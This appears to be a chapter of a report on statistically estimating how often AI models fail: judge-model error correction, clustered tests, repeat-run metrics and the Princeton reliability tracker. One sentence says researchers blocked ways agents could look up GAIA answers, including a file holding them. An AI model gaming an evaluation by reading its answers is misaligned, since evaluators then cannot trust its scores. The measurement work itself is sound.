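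Their claim that people can't reason with a model applies better to a fixed risk score than to today's language models, which can take in new information during a conversation. For example, a customer can tell a billing assistant that it overlooked a payment. But being able to change the assistant's reply doesn't give her a right to appeal, because the assistant can't be accountable for the decision and may give in to a bad objection or reject a good one.

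Someone who cares only about consequences might treat an appeal as a way to reduce the cost of errors. If appeals cut the cost of a wrong answer to a business from €196 to €76, the business threshold would rise from 2% to 5%. Smart and colleagues' argument goes further and implies that, if the assistant could cut off a customer's service for an unpaid bill, the company would owe her a way to challenge the decision and a person accountable for it, even if only one such decision in a thousand was wrong.

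## Estimating the failure rate from tests

Once a company has settled the process, the cases and the standard, it can run tests and count failures. It should choose the tests according to what it wants to find out. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, in which engineers look for faults to remove, from acceptance testing, in which an assessor checks whether the system fails rarely enough in its intended use. Debug tests should therefore concentrate on cases the system finds difficult, while acceptance tests should be typical of ordinary use.

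Suppose an engineer at the billing company writes 200 tricky tax questions, and the assistant gets 60 wrong. This is useful debug testing because the engineer learns what to fix. But the 30% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often customers get wrong answers, because customers seldom ask questions like these.

### Faults and failures

Adams's study of IBM software found that many faults almost never cause a failure. Few later studies could repeat this work because, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*, most data on faults don't include how much people used the software. Adams had this information because IBM charged customers by machine use.

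*Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprinted Adams's figures for nine products. The table below combines the eight groups of faults into four.

| Average use before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures that users see |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 to 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 to 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 to 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
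| 1.58 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

Removing the rarest 61.6% of the faults would prevent fewer than 3% of the failures, while removing the most active 1.4% would prevent more than half. Cobb and Mills therefore wanted testers to draw tests at random from the software's expected use, which tends to reveal the frequent failures first. They calculated that fixing the next fault found this way would lengthen the average time between failures about 21 times as much as fixing the next one found by coverage testing, in which engineers write tests for every path through a program. Their calculation assumes that coverage testing finds rare and frequent failures equally easily, so the factor of 21 is only a rough guide.

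A company also cannot calculate the new failure rate by subtracting the faults it has fixed, because a fix can introduce new faults. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from earlier attempts to fix other failures. Similarly, an engineer who rewrites the billing assistant's system prompt to correct one tax answer could make several other answers wrong.

Rare faults still matter to a company with many customers. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use would cause about 200 failures if a million customers each used the software for a year. If each failure exposed private data, the company would want to fix that fault first, and debug testing is the better way to find it.

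### From usage records to an interval

To estimate the failure rate for business customers, the company first needs their operational profile. Suppose it has run a trial with some businesses, and its staff sort a random sample of 1,000 requests into 300 balance questions, 400 disputed charges and 300 tax questions. Zhao notes that privacy limits which records a company can use and that important kinds of request may rarely appear in them, so the company may have to collect examples of those deliberately.

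Next, the company draws 500 requests of each kind at random from the records (stratified sampling), runs them through the assistant and has its staff grade the replies. Suppose the assistant fails on 5 balance questions, 30 disputed charges and 100 tax questions. That is 135 failures in 1,500 tests, or 9%. Weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of business tasks gives an estimate of 8.7%.

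Finally, the company works out how far chance could have moved this estimate. Let $n_k$ be the number of tests of kind $k$, with $\pi_k$ and $f_k$ again its share of tasks and its failure rate. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k^2\,\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k}} .$$

For business customers, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 7.3% to 10.1%. Even the low end is far above the 2% business threshold, so more tests wouldn't change the decision.

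An equal split is somewhat inefficient, because tax questions contribute about 59% of the variance (the square of the standard error) and balance questions only 4%. For a fixed total, the standard error is smallest when the number of tests of each kind is proportional to $\pi_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$. The company would then run 183 balance questions, 582 disputes and 735 tax questions, which would cut the standard error to 0.63 points. For households, the best split is 916 balance questions, 492 disputes and 92 tax questions, so no single test set is best for both groups. To calculate either split, the company first needs rough failure rates from a pilot.

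The share of each kind of request is also an estimate. With 1,000 sorted requests, uncertainty about the business mix raises the standard error only from 0.70 to 0.74 points, but with 100 requests it would raise it to about 1.04. Standard error formulas don't account for the risk that the trial customers differ from the businesses that will sign up later.

A company can include debug tests in the estimate if it knows how often each kind of case appears in the tests relative to customer use, and weights the results to compensate. Zhao warns that weighting can't make up for kinds of task that nobody tested.

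### Bounds from tests without a failure

Balance questions are the only kind that the assistant might answer well enough for businesses. The company wants to show that the assistant's failure rate on them is below 2%, so it needs an upper bound as well as an estimate.

The simplest way to get one is to run tests until there are enough successes in a row. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is 5% or less, a service that bad would rarely produce a perfect run, so an assessor who sees one can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. Setting $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

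$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The middle column is close to $3/p$, which is easy to remember. The method quickly becomes impractical as the failure rate to be ruled out gets smaller. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such tests. For a privacy leak that must almost never happen, the company needs other evidence, such as a design in which the assistant can't open another customer's records.

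A service can easily fail the test even when its true failure rate is below the limit. An assistant that fails on 1% of balance questions has only a 22% chance of answering 149 of them without a failure. To have about an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 2%, the company would need roughly 1,000 tests, of which up to 12 could fail. The 500 balance questions in the stratified test are too few. With five failures, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.1%, just above the 2% limit. Zhao describes a similar case in which the estimate is 1.8%, the upper bound is 2.9% and the limit is 2.5%. The assessor should not accept the service on this evidence, although the true rate may well be below the limit.

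The bound is valid only if the assessor fixes the number of tests beforehand and reports every attempt. A service that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, but a company that made 20 attempts, with new questions each time, would have a 63% chance of at least one run with no failures. If engineers change the assistant after a failure, the new configuration needs a new set of tests.

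### Tests that share a cause

All these calculations assume that tests fail independently, but failures often share a cause. A customer with an unusual contract may get a wrong answer every time she asks about her bill. Suppose the company grades 2,000 household conversations, ten from each of 200 customers, and the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. If one of a customer's conversations fails, another has about a 22% chance of failing, compared with 2.28% for household conversations in general.

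To see the effect on the estimate, write $m$ for the number of conversations per customer and $\rho$ for the correlation. Each conversation adds its own variance to the customer's total, plus a fraction $\rho$ of that variance for each of the other $m-1$ conversations. The variance is therefore larger than it would be with independent tests by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+9\times0.2=2.8 .$$

Dividing 2,000 by 2.8 gives 714, so the 2,000 conversations carry about as much information as 714 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.33 to 0.56 points, and the 95% interval widens from 1.6%–2.9% to 1.2%–3.4%. The company could have got the same precision by grading one conversation from each of 714 customers, at about a third of the grading cost.

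If the test data already contain ten conversations from each of 200 customers, resampling whole customers gives a confidence interval that accounts for this grouping. A program draws 200 customers at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the failure rate from their conversations, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which customers happened to be in the test. Zhao recommends recording which conversations share a customer, an incident or a version of the retrieved documents, because an assessor who doesn't know the groups can't allow for them.

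Resampling can't reveal the effect of a condition that was the same in every test. If the company ran all 2,000 conversations in a week when the policy documents were correct, the data don't show how much worse the assistant does when a document is out of date. Spreading the tests over several months would help more than running another 2,000 in the same week.

### Errors by the judge

The company's staff can't grade thousands of conversations every month, so the company may use a language model as the judge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls such automated grading "increasingly central" to how organizations measure AI capabilities. But the judge makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can distort the estimated failure rate.

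Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of successes. On household tasks it flags

$$0.8\times2.28\%+0.03\times97.72\%=4.8\% ,$$

more than twice the true rate. Over 60% of the replies it flags are actually fine. For business tasks it reports 9.7% instead of 8.7%, and for tax questions 18.4% instead of 20%. The errors cancel at a true failure rate of 13%. Below that the judge overstates the rate, and above it the judge understates it. This judge could never show that balance questions meet the 2% business threshold, because it would flag 3% of replies even if every one were right.

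If the company knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can undo their effect on the total. Write $r$ for the rate the judge reports, $s$ for the share of failures it catches and $w$ for the share of successes it wrongly flags. Then $r=sf+w(1-f)$, and solving for the true failure rate $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{r-w}{s-w} .$$

For household tasks this is (4.76% − 3%)/(80% − 3%), or 2.28%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The formula doesn't work when the denominator is zero, because a judge that flags failures and successes equally often provides no information about the failure rate.

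The company has to estimate $s$ and $w$ from replies that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. The paper tests the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For all six models studied, the correction brought the estimated win rate closer to the rate from human votes, and the 95% intervals contained the human rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

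A company that has people grade some replies could ignore the judge and calculate the failure rate from those replies alone. The table compares the two ways of using 300 human grades, based on the formula of Lee and colleagues. The comparison assumes the judge can grade so many other replies that only the error in $s$ and $w$ matters.

| Tasks | True failure rate | Rate the judge reports | Standard error, people only | Standard error, corrected judge |
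|---|---|---|---|---|
| All household tasks | 2.28% | 4.8% | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| All business tasks | 8.7% | 9.7% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Tax questions | 20% | 18.4% | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

The judge helps with tax questions but makes the household estimate worse, because nearly all household replies are successes and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to all of them. If the judge flags 4% of successes when the company believes it flags 3%, the corrected household rate is 3.5% instead of 2.28%.

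Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge model improves on human grading. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong replies must be correct about 98% of the time if the failure rate is 2.28%, and about 85% of the time if it is 50%. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for that task, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

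The correction can also go wrong when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the company measures its judge on the current assistant and reuses the figures for a new version whose mistakes sound more convincing. The new version fails on 10% of business tasks, but the judge catches only 60% of these failures. It flags 8.7% of the tasks as failures, which the correction turns into 7.4%. The current version fails on 8.7%, so the company would wrongly conclude that the new one is better.

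Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. For one judge, Mistral Large, $s-w$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, hardly better than chance. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. On mathematics questions, the judge's values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. Fiedler recommends reporting $s-w$ for each model and being wary when it is small or differs between models. Checking this requires human grades for every model, so reusing the error rates saves less human grading.

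Another method, prediction-powered inference, relies less on a good judge. It starts with the failure rate among the replies that people graded, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's flag rates on all replies and on the graded ones. If people found failures in 2% of the graded replies, and the judge flagged 4% of those but 4.8% of all replies, the simplest version adds the difference of 0.8 points and estimates 2.8%. A version that gives a poor judge less weight performed well in Fiedler's simulations. Lee and colleagues object that the method is biased if the graded replies have a different failure rate from the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

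Each method therefore depends on a different condition. A company that picks replies for human grading at random from the current tests meets the condition for prediction-powered inference. A company that reuses old human grades has to argue that its judge still makes mistakes at the same rates, which is more plausible within one kind of request than across all three. Both methods treat the human grades as correct, so neither will find a mistake that is convincing enough to fool both the human graders and the judge.

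### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

Even with a perfect judge, a test score can be used to estimate two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

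Accuracy on the tested questions and accuracy on tax questions in general can have different margins of error. Suppose the company puts 100 tax questions to the assistant ten times each and gets 80% right answers. If the assistant always gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong, its accuracy on these 100 questions is 80% with no uncertainty. But another 100 questions might have included more hard ones, so the standard error for tax questions in general is 4 points. Repeating the same questions will never reduce that error, because the ten answers to each question form a cluster, like ten conversations with the same customer, but with a correlation of 1. If instead the assistant has an 80% chance of success on every question each time, all 1,000 answers are independent and both standard errors are 1.3 points.

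Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares ways of calculating confidence intervals for the models' accuracy. Evaluators often calculate the standard error of the average score as if each question were an independent draw. The resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's fixed questions. They are valid for generalized accuracy, which covers new questions of the same sort, though running each question more times can narrow them. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reader couldn't infer which model would do better on new questions.

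The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which statisticians in other fields have long used. A simple one estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. For model $j$ and question $i$,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=a_j-d_i ,\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The last part is the assumption that difficulties follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, which lets the evaluator treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. A model with an ability of 1.39 correctly answers a question of average difficulty 80% of the time, a question one unit harder 60% of the time, and a question one unit easier 92% of the time. "Mixed" means that the formula combines fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with random ones, such as the difficulties.

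In the NIST tests, mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The mixed models also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for them. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: Penguins in a Table, which has questions about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which has questions about whether arguments are valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, their answers to the table questions were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to the next. Writing new questions is therefore the better way to improve an estimate for table questions in general, while repeating questions is more useful for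 Formal Fallacies.

The extra precision of a mixed model can affect a conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, using a mixed model that allows for differences between papers. Comparing the averages for each paper gave borderline evidence (p = 0.046) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was factually correct less often than the top-rated human reviewer. The mixed model, which used every individual comment, gave p < 0.001. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how papers or questions vary. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions, but should be suspicious if a conclusion holds only under the mixed model.

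For the billing company, generalized accuracy is the more relevant measure because next month's customers will ask new questions. But it covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of hard questions, its generalized accuracy is the model's accuracy on hard questions in general.

### Pooling related kinds of task

A company may have only a handful of tests for a rare kind of request. HIP-LLM, a method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues released in November 2025, supplements them with information from related kinds of request. It arranges tasks in nested groups. In the experiments, the coding domain contains two test sets, MBPP (basic Python exercises) and DS-1000 (data-science problems), and the reasoning domain contains BoolQ and RACE-H.

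The borrowing works by partial pooling. Suppose a small group has $x$ failures in $n$ tests, the wider group around it has an average failure rate of $g$, and the assessor considers that average to be worth $\nu$ tests' evidence about the small group. The pooled estimate is

$$\frac{x+\nu g}{n+\nu} .$$

In the earlier household tests, the assistant failed on two of five tax questions about digital purchases. If the 20% failure rate for tax is given the weight of 20 tests, the estimate for digital purchases is (2 + 4)/(5 + 20), or 24%, instead of 40%. With 200 failures in 500 tests, the estimate would be 39%, because the group's own 500 tests would far outweigh the 20. HIP-LLM estimates $g$ and $\nu$ from the results of all the groups in a domain. If the groups behave alike, $\nu$ is large and the pooling is strong.

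Like other Bayesian methods, HIP-LLM needs a prior, a probability distribution representing what the assessor believed before seeing the test results. Reasonable assessors may choose different priors, so HIP-LLM takes a set of them and reports the range of estimates they produce. If assessors disagreed only about whether $\nu$ is 5 or 100, and 40% of tests failed, the estimated failure rate for digital purchases would range from 21% to 30% after five tests and from 37% to 40% after 500.

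Translating beliefs into such a set can be hard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. They represent this belief with a distribution whose average is $a/(a+b)$, letting $a$ range from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. But these ranges also allow $a=8$ with $b=4$, which gives an average of 67%, a value the assessor had ruled out.

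HIP-LLM then weights the groups by the operational profile, which is why GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 13% to 41% when only the assumed mix of BoolQ and RACE-H questions changed. The same change lowers the chance of ten successes in a row from about 26% to 0.5%. Further testing on the two sets would not narrow this gap, because it comes entirely from the assumption about what users ask.

There is only weak evidence that HIP-LLM's estimates are more accurate than those of simpler methods. The HIP-LLM paper simulated 19,000 tests on a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. Given the correct mix of tasks, HIP-LLM's central estimates were off by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and a simple model with no pooling was off by 0.7. Given a wrong mix, HIP-LLM was off by less than 0.1 points. That smaller error is probably luck, since a wrong mix can't be expected to help, so the simulation doesn't show an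 advantage for pooling. The methods also had similar errors with 1,900 tests. HIP-LLM's clearer benefit is that readers can see how much an estimate depends on the prior.

The method treats domains as unrelated, so poor results in coding don't change the estimate for reasoning. An assessor who thinks the two are related can place both under a larger group. The method also assumes that, given each group's failure rate, each task succeeds or fails independently of the others, so it doesn't cover agents with memory.

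Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied how memory breaks this assumption by putting 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session. They represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5% to 94% or 94.5%, which moved the overall estimate only slightly. But raising the average success rate doesn't model clustered failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much wider the interval should be.

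## Measuring variation across repeated runs and reworded requests

The billing assistant fails on 6% of disputed charges. These failures could be random, meaning that the assistant has a 6% chance of failing on every dispute, or fixed, meaning that it always fails on 6% of disputes and never on the others. Running each dispute once isn't enough to determine which kind they are.

Running each dispute eight times can show whether failures are random or whether the same disputes fail every time. If failures are random, the chance that all eight runs of a dispute succeed is $0.94^8$, or 61%. If the same disputes always fail, 94% of disputes succeed all eight times. In both cases, if eight different customers each bring a dispute, each has a 6% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the chance that all eight get a right one is 61%.

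The difference between random and fixed failures matters when the same request comes back. A customer who questions the same fee every month will get a wrong answer now and then if failures are random, but every time or never if they are fixed. Asking again or comparing two replies to the same question helps with random failures but not fixed ones. The company has to find the requests that always fail and send them to a clerk.

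Two runs per dispute are enough to tell roughly whether failures are random or fixed. If they are random, the outcome changes between runs on 2 × 6% × 94%, or 11.3%, of disputes. If they are fixed, it never changes. Statisticians summarize this pattern with the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines as the share of variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for random failures and 1 for fixed ones. If the outcome changed on 5% of disputes, the correlation would be about 0.56.

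### Success in every run and in at least one

Evaluators use two measures of repeated success. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the service succeeds on task $i$, and $N$ for the number of tasks. Then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac1N\sum_i p_i^{\,k},\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_i\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr].$$

Averaged over tasks, pass^$k$ is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, and pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one does. With one run, both equal the ordinary success rate.

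| Failures on 6% of disputes | All 8 runs succeed | At least one of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | almost 100% |
| Fixed | 94% | 94% |

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@$k$ for work such as writing code or generating ideas, where a person can choose the best of several attempts, and pass$^k$ for agents that act without supervision. A customer with a billing question sees only one reply, so success in one of eight runs doesn't help her unless the company can recognize the right reply. The number of runs should also reflect how often the same request will recur, because requiring twenty successes in a row is strict for a question a customer asks once.

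To estimate pass$^k$, an evaluator runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. *WRIT* (2026) calculates $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for each task, which is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and averages it over the tasks. Some evaluators use $(c/n)^k$ instead, which tends to be too high. With eight runs of each dispute and random failures, the estimate would average 72% instead of 61%.

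In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times per model. In a typical task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a booking or processes a refund. A program then checks that the right records changed and no others did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs and had an estimated 47.5% chance of succeeding on all 20 runs of the same task. With a uniform 66.5% chance on every task, that figure would have been 0.03%. Many of its failures must therefore come from tasks it fails on almost every run. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but had an 11% chance of succeeding all 20 times. Li and colleagues used the shortcut, so their figures for 20 successes in a row are probably somewhat high.

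OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, almost the same as Opus. Li and colleagues' standard errors imply that differences between tasks account for roughly 80% of the variance in Opus's outcomes but less than 60% in GPT-5.4's. A company that can identify difficult tasks and give them to people would therefore have a reason to prefer Opus that the averages don't show.

### Local probabilistic robustness

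Repeated runs keep the wording fixed, but customers ask for the same thing in different ways. Zhao uses the term local probabilistic robustness for how often a service meets the requirement across the realistic versions of one task. The versions can differ in wording, language or the layout of an attachment, or in which of several valid passages the service retrieves. Write $K_u(x\mid d)$ for the probability that a customer in group $u$ who brings task $d$ presents it as input $x$, and $s(x)$ for the chance of success on that input. The local robustness for the task is

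$$r(d)=\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,s(x).$$

Suppose customers dispute a duplicate charge in three ways.

| Version of the request | Share of customers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 70% | 3% |
| A hurried message with typos | 20% | 7% |
| A pasted bank statement with a short question | 10% | 25% |
| **All versions** | | **6%** |

Local robustness here is 94%. A company that tested only the plain question would report a failure rate of 3%, half the true figure. If 40% of customers pasted a statement and only 40% asked plainly, the failure rate would rise to 12.6%, even though neither the assistant nor what customers wanted had changed.

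This calculation is needed only when the test set has one version of each task. A random sample of real requests already contains customers' wordings in the right proportions, and Zhao warns against counting that variation twice.

Evaluators who write their own variations of a request have to show that the variations are equivalent, meaning that the task and the set of acceptable answers stay the same. "Can I still dispute this charge?" and "I want to dispute this charge" are worded similarly, but a reply that gives only the deadline answers the first and not the second. A program that measures text similarity can't determine whether variations are equivalent, so someone has to check them against this definition.

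The evaluator also needs to know how often each version occurs. Zhao suggests looking at how users have edited their requests and asking people to write the same request in their own words. If the shares remain uncertain, a cautious evaluator can use the worst plausible mix. For example, if pasted statements make up 5% to 20% of these requests, and plain questions make up the difference, the failure rate is between 4.9% and 8.2%, and the evaluator would report 8.2%. Zhao also wants evaluators to test such assumptions by using them to predict failures in later use.

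### How much wording and format matter

The best-known measurement is by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who changed only superficial features of prompts, such as separators, capitalization and spacing (*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats when the prompt included worked examples. This is an extreme case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the largest difference for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4.

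Recent models can still be sensitive to wording on some tasks. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer simple questions in a set number of words. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but only 36.7% of the time with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because two separate runs of the first wording on eleven models gave 49.5% and 49.2%. Wording also changed how the models ranked, with Claude Opus 4.8 first of the eleven on the first wording but fifth on "Use no word count except N". These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, because few people phrase a request that last way, and the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off.

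On other tasks, the prompt makes almost no difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models questions from the US law school admission test with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, or with a required answer format. Frontier models scored between 97% and 99% in all three cases. However, models that make so few errors have little room to vary, and three prompts are a small sample of what users might write.

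A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added irrelevant statements to logic problems. This changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely moved. Some of these answers might have changed without the added statements, so an evaluator should also run the original wording twice and attribute to the rewording only the changes beyond those seen between the two original runs.

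The scoring program can also make a model appear sensitive to format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined 140,000 replies from four models and found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether the program could read the answer. A reply the program can't read is a real failure if other software has to process it, but a customer who reads it herself may not notice a problem.

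Some researchers look for wordings that make a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write such paraphrases. On one set of factual questions that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it got 7.3% wrong when given a single paraphrase of each. When given a group of paraphrases, it got at least one wrong for 13.3% of the questions. These paraphrases are useful for debug testing, but because they were written to cause errors, the error rates don't show how often customers would get wrong answers.

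### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton combine repeated runs and reworded requests with other tests under the broader definition of agent reliability described earlier. They score twelve metrics from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
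| | Action mix | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action in each run |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady its cost and time are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
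| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, and $T$ the number of tasks. Then

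$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2 .$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs agree and 0.36 if four succeed and one fails. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, explains the mistake and credits the readers who found it.

Each robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers subtract the usual Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. The overall score is

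$$\mathcal R=\tfrac13\bigl(\mathcal R_{\text{Con}}+\mathcal R_{\text{Pred}}+\mathcal R_{\text{Rob}}\bigr).$$

The consistency term averages the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, and the predictability term is the Brier score alone. The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score because good behavior on most tasks could hide a rare catastrophe.

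They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, rewrote each instruction five ways in the style of hurried users, and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task.

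Agents often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so an agent's confidence on GAIA might roughly match its overall success rate without separating the tasks it failed from those it completed. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

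The tracker's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't yet cover models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable by these metrics. Before the final runs, the researchers blocked several ways agents could look up GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them.

### Why these scores are not failure rates

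Rabanser and colleagues avoid the engineering definition of reliability because they think its terms are still too unclear when applied to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people may disagree about whether it failed. It can also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of tasks over which to calculate a failure rate. Its surroundings also keep changing.

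This is a fair description of a general agent on the open web, but less so of a billing assistant, because the company deploying it can define failure and sample its customers' requests. Averaging over a benchmark also requires a distribution. It gives every task equal weight, and that weighting is an operational profile, though probably not one that any user has. Zhao similarly objects that benchmark averages in general can't show how often a service will fail a particular group of users.

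The scores also mix different things. One agent on the tracker succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but has an overall reliability of 0.69, partly because it fails consistently and loses little accuracy when conditions change. The agent with the top score, 0.87, succeeds on 74.6%. Although the metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, an agent with 94% accuracy can't score below 0.77 for outcome consistency, even if all its failures are random. The robustness ratio can also make a large change look small. If rewording raised the billing assistant's failure rate on disputes from 6% to 10%, its prompt robustness would still be 0.96. If rewording corrected as many answers as it made wrong, the ratio would be 1.

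Even so, the separate scores are useful as diagnostics. A low prompt robustness score, for example, gives the billing company a reason to test more wordings. It would still have to test its own customers' requests to find out how many get wrong answers.

### Whether combining models helps

A company might try to reduce failures by asking several times and taking a majority vote. If each of three answers is wrong with probability $f$, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability

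$$3f^2-2f^3 .$$

For disputed charges, this would cut the failure rate from 6% to about 1%. But three runs of the same assistant achieve this only if its failures are random. If they are fixed, all three runs fail on the same disputes and the rate stays at 6%.

Using three different models helps only to the extent that they fail on different tasks. Suppose each model fails on 20% of cross-border tax questions. If the failures were independent, all three models would fail together on 0.8% of questions, and a majority vote would fail on 10.4%. But if half of each model's failures have a shared cause, such as an outdated policy document that all three read, they fail together on about 10% of questions, and a majority vote fails on 13%. Models can also share mistakes because they learned from similar text.

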